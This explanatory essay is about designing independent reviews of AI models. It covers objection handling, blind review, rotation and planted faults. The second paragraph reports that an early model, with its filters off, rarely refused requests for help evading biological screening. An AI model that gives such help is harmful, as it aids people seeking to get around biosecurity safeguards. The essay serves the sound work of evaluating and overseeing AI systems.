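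A developer can investigate every objection instead of having the reviewers vote. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the models was right 98 percent of the time, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer. A reviewer who finds a fault in a model can usually demonstrate it, and the others can then check it. If the developer investigates every objection, a fault gets through only when all the reviewers miss it. This approach also produces more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 10 percent of sound models, 27 percent of sound models will face at least one objection.

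Giving reviewers different information has worked in at least one recent case. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI let SecureBio, an outside group that specializes in biological risks, test its new model with the outer layer of safeguards, a set of filters, switched off. Without the filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. The system refused every such request with the filters on, so a reviewer who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all the requests even without the filters. The review took less than three weeks and ended four days before the release.

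The case for blind review, in which reviewers form a view before learning what others concluded, rests partly on a famous fingerprint error. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert, who all knew of the earlier conclusion, confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) later gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match years before, but said it was the mistaken Mayfield pair. Four of the five changed their verdict, a large effect in a very small sample.

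An AI evaluator could likewise test a model and write down a provisional conclusion before reading the developer's risk report. The evaluator should then read the report and talk to other reviewers, since some disagreements come from misunderstandings. In the *TASTE* project, researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, so the increase did not come simply from partners persuading each other.

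The evidence for rotation is less direct. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese companies that had to change the partner in charge of their audit. Auditors made more corrections to the accounts in a new partner's first year, which fits the idea that a new reviewer notices more errors. But they also made more in the old partner's last year, probably because that partner knew a successor would soon look at the work. Rotation therefore seems to work partly through incentives. It would do little about a shared blind spot if the new reviewer had the same training and used the same tests.

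A developer can measure how much its reviewers' misses overlap by planting known faults. If two teams each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, including 12 that both miss, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the developer would gain more from a different kind of reviewer than from another similar one. But people can plant only the faults they think of. Early versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test set passed all of their own checks, up to 62 per version, yet later reviews found nine defects across those versions. Someone who works with neither team should therefore choose some of the planted faults.
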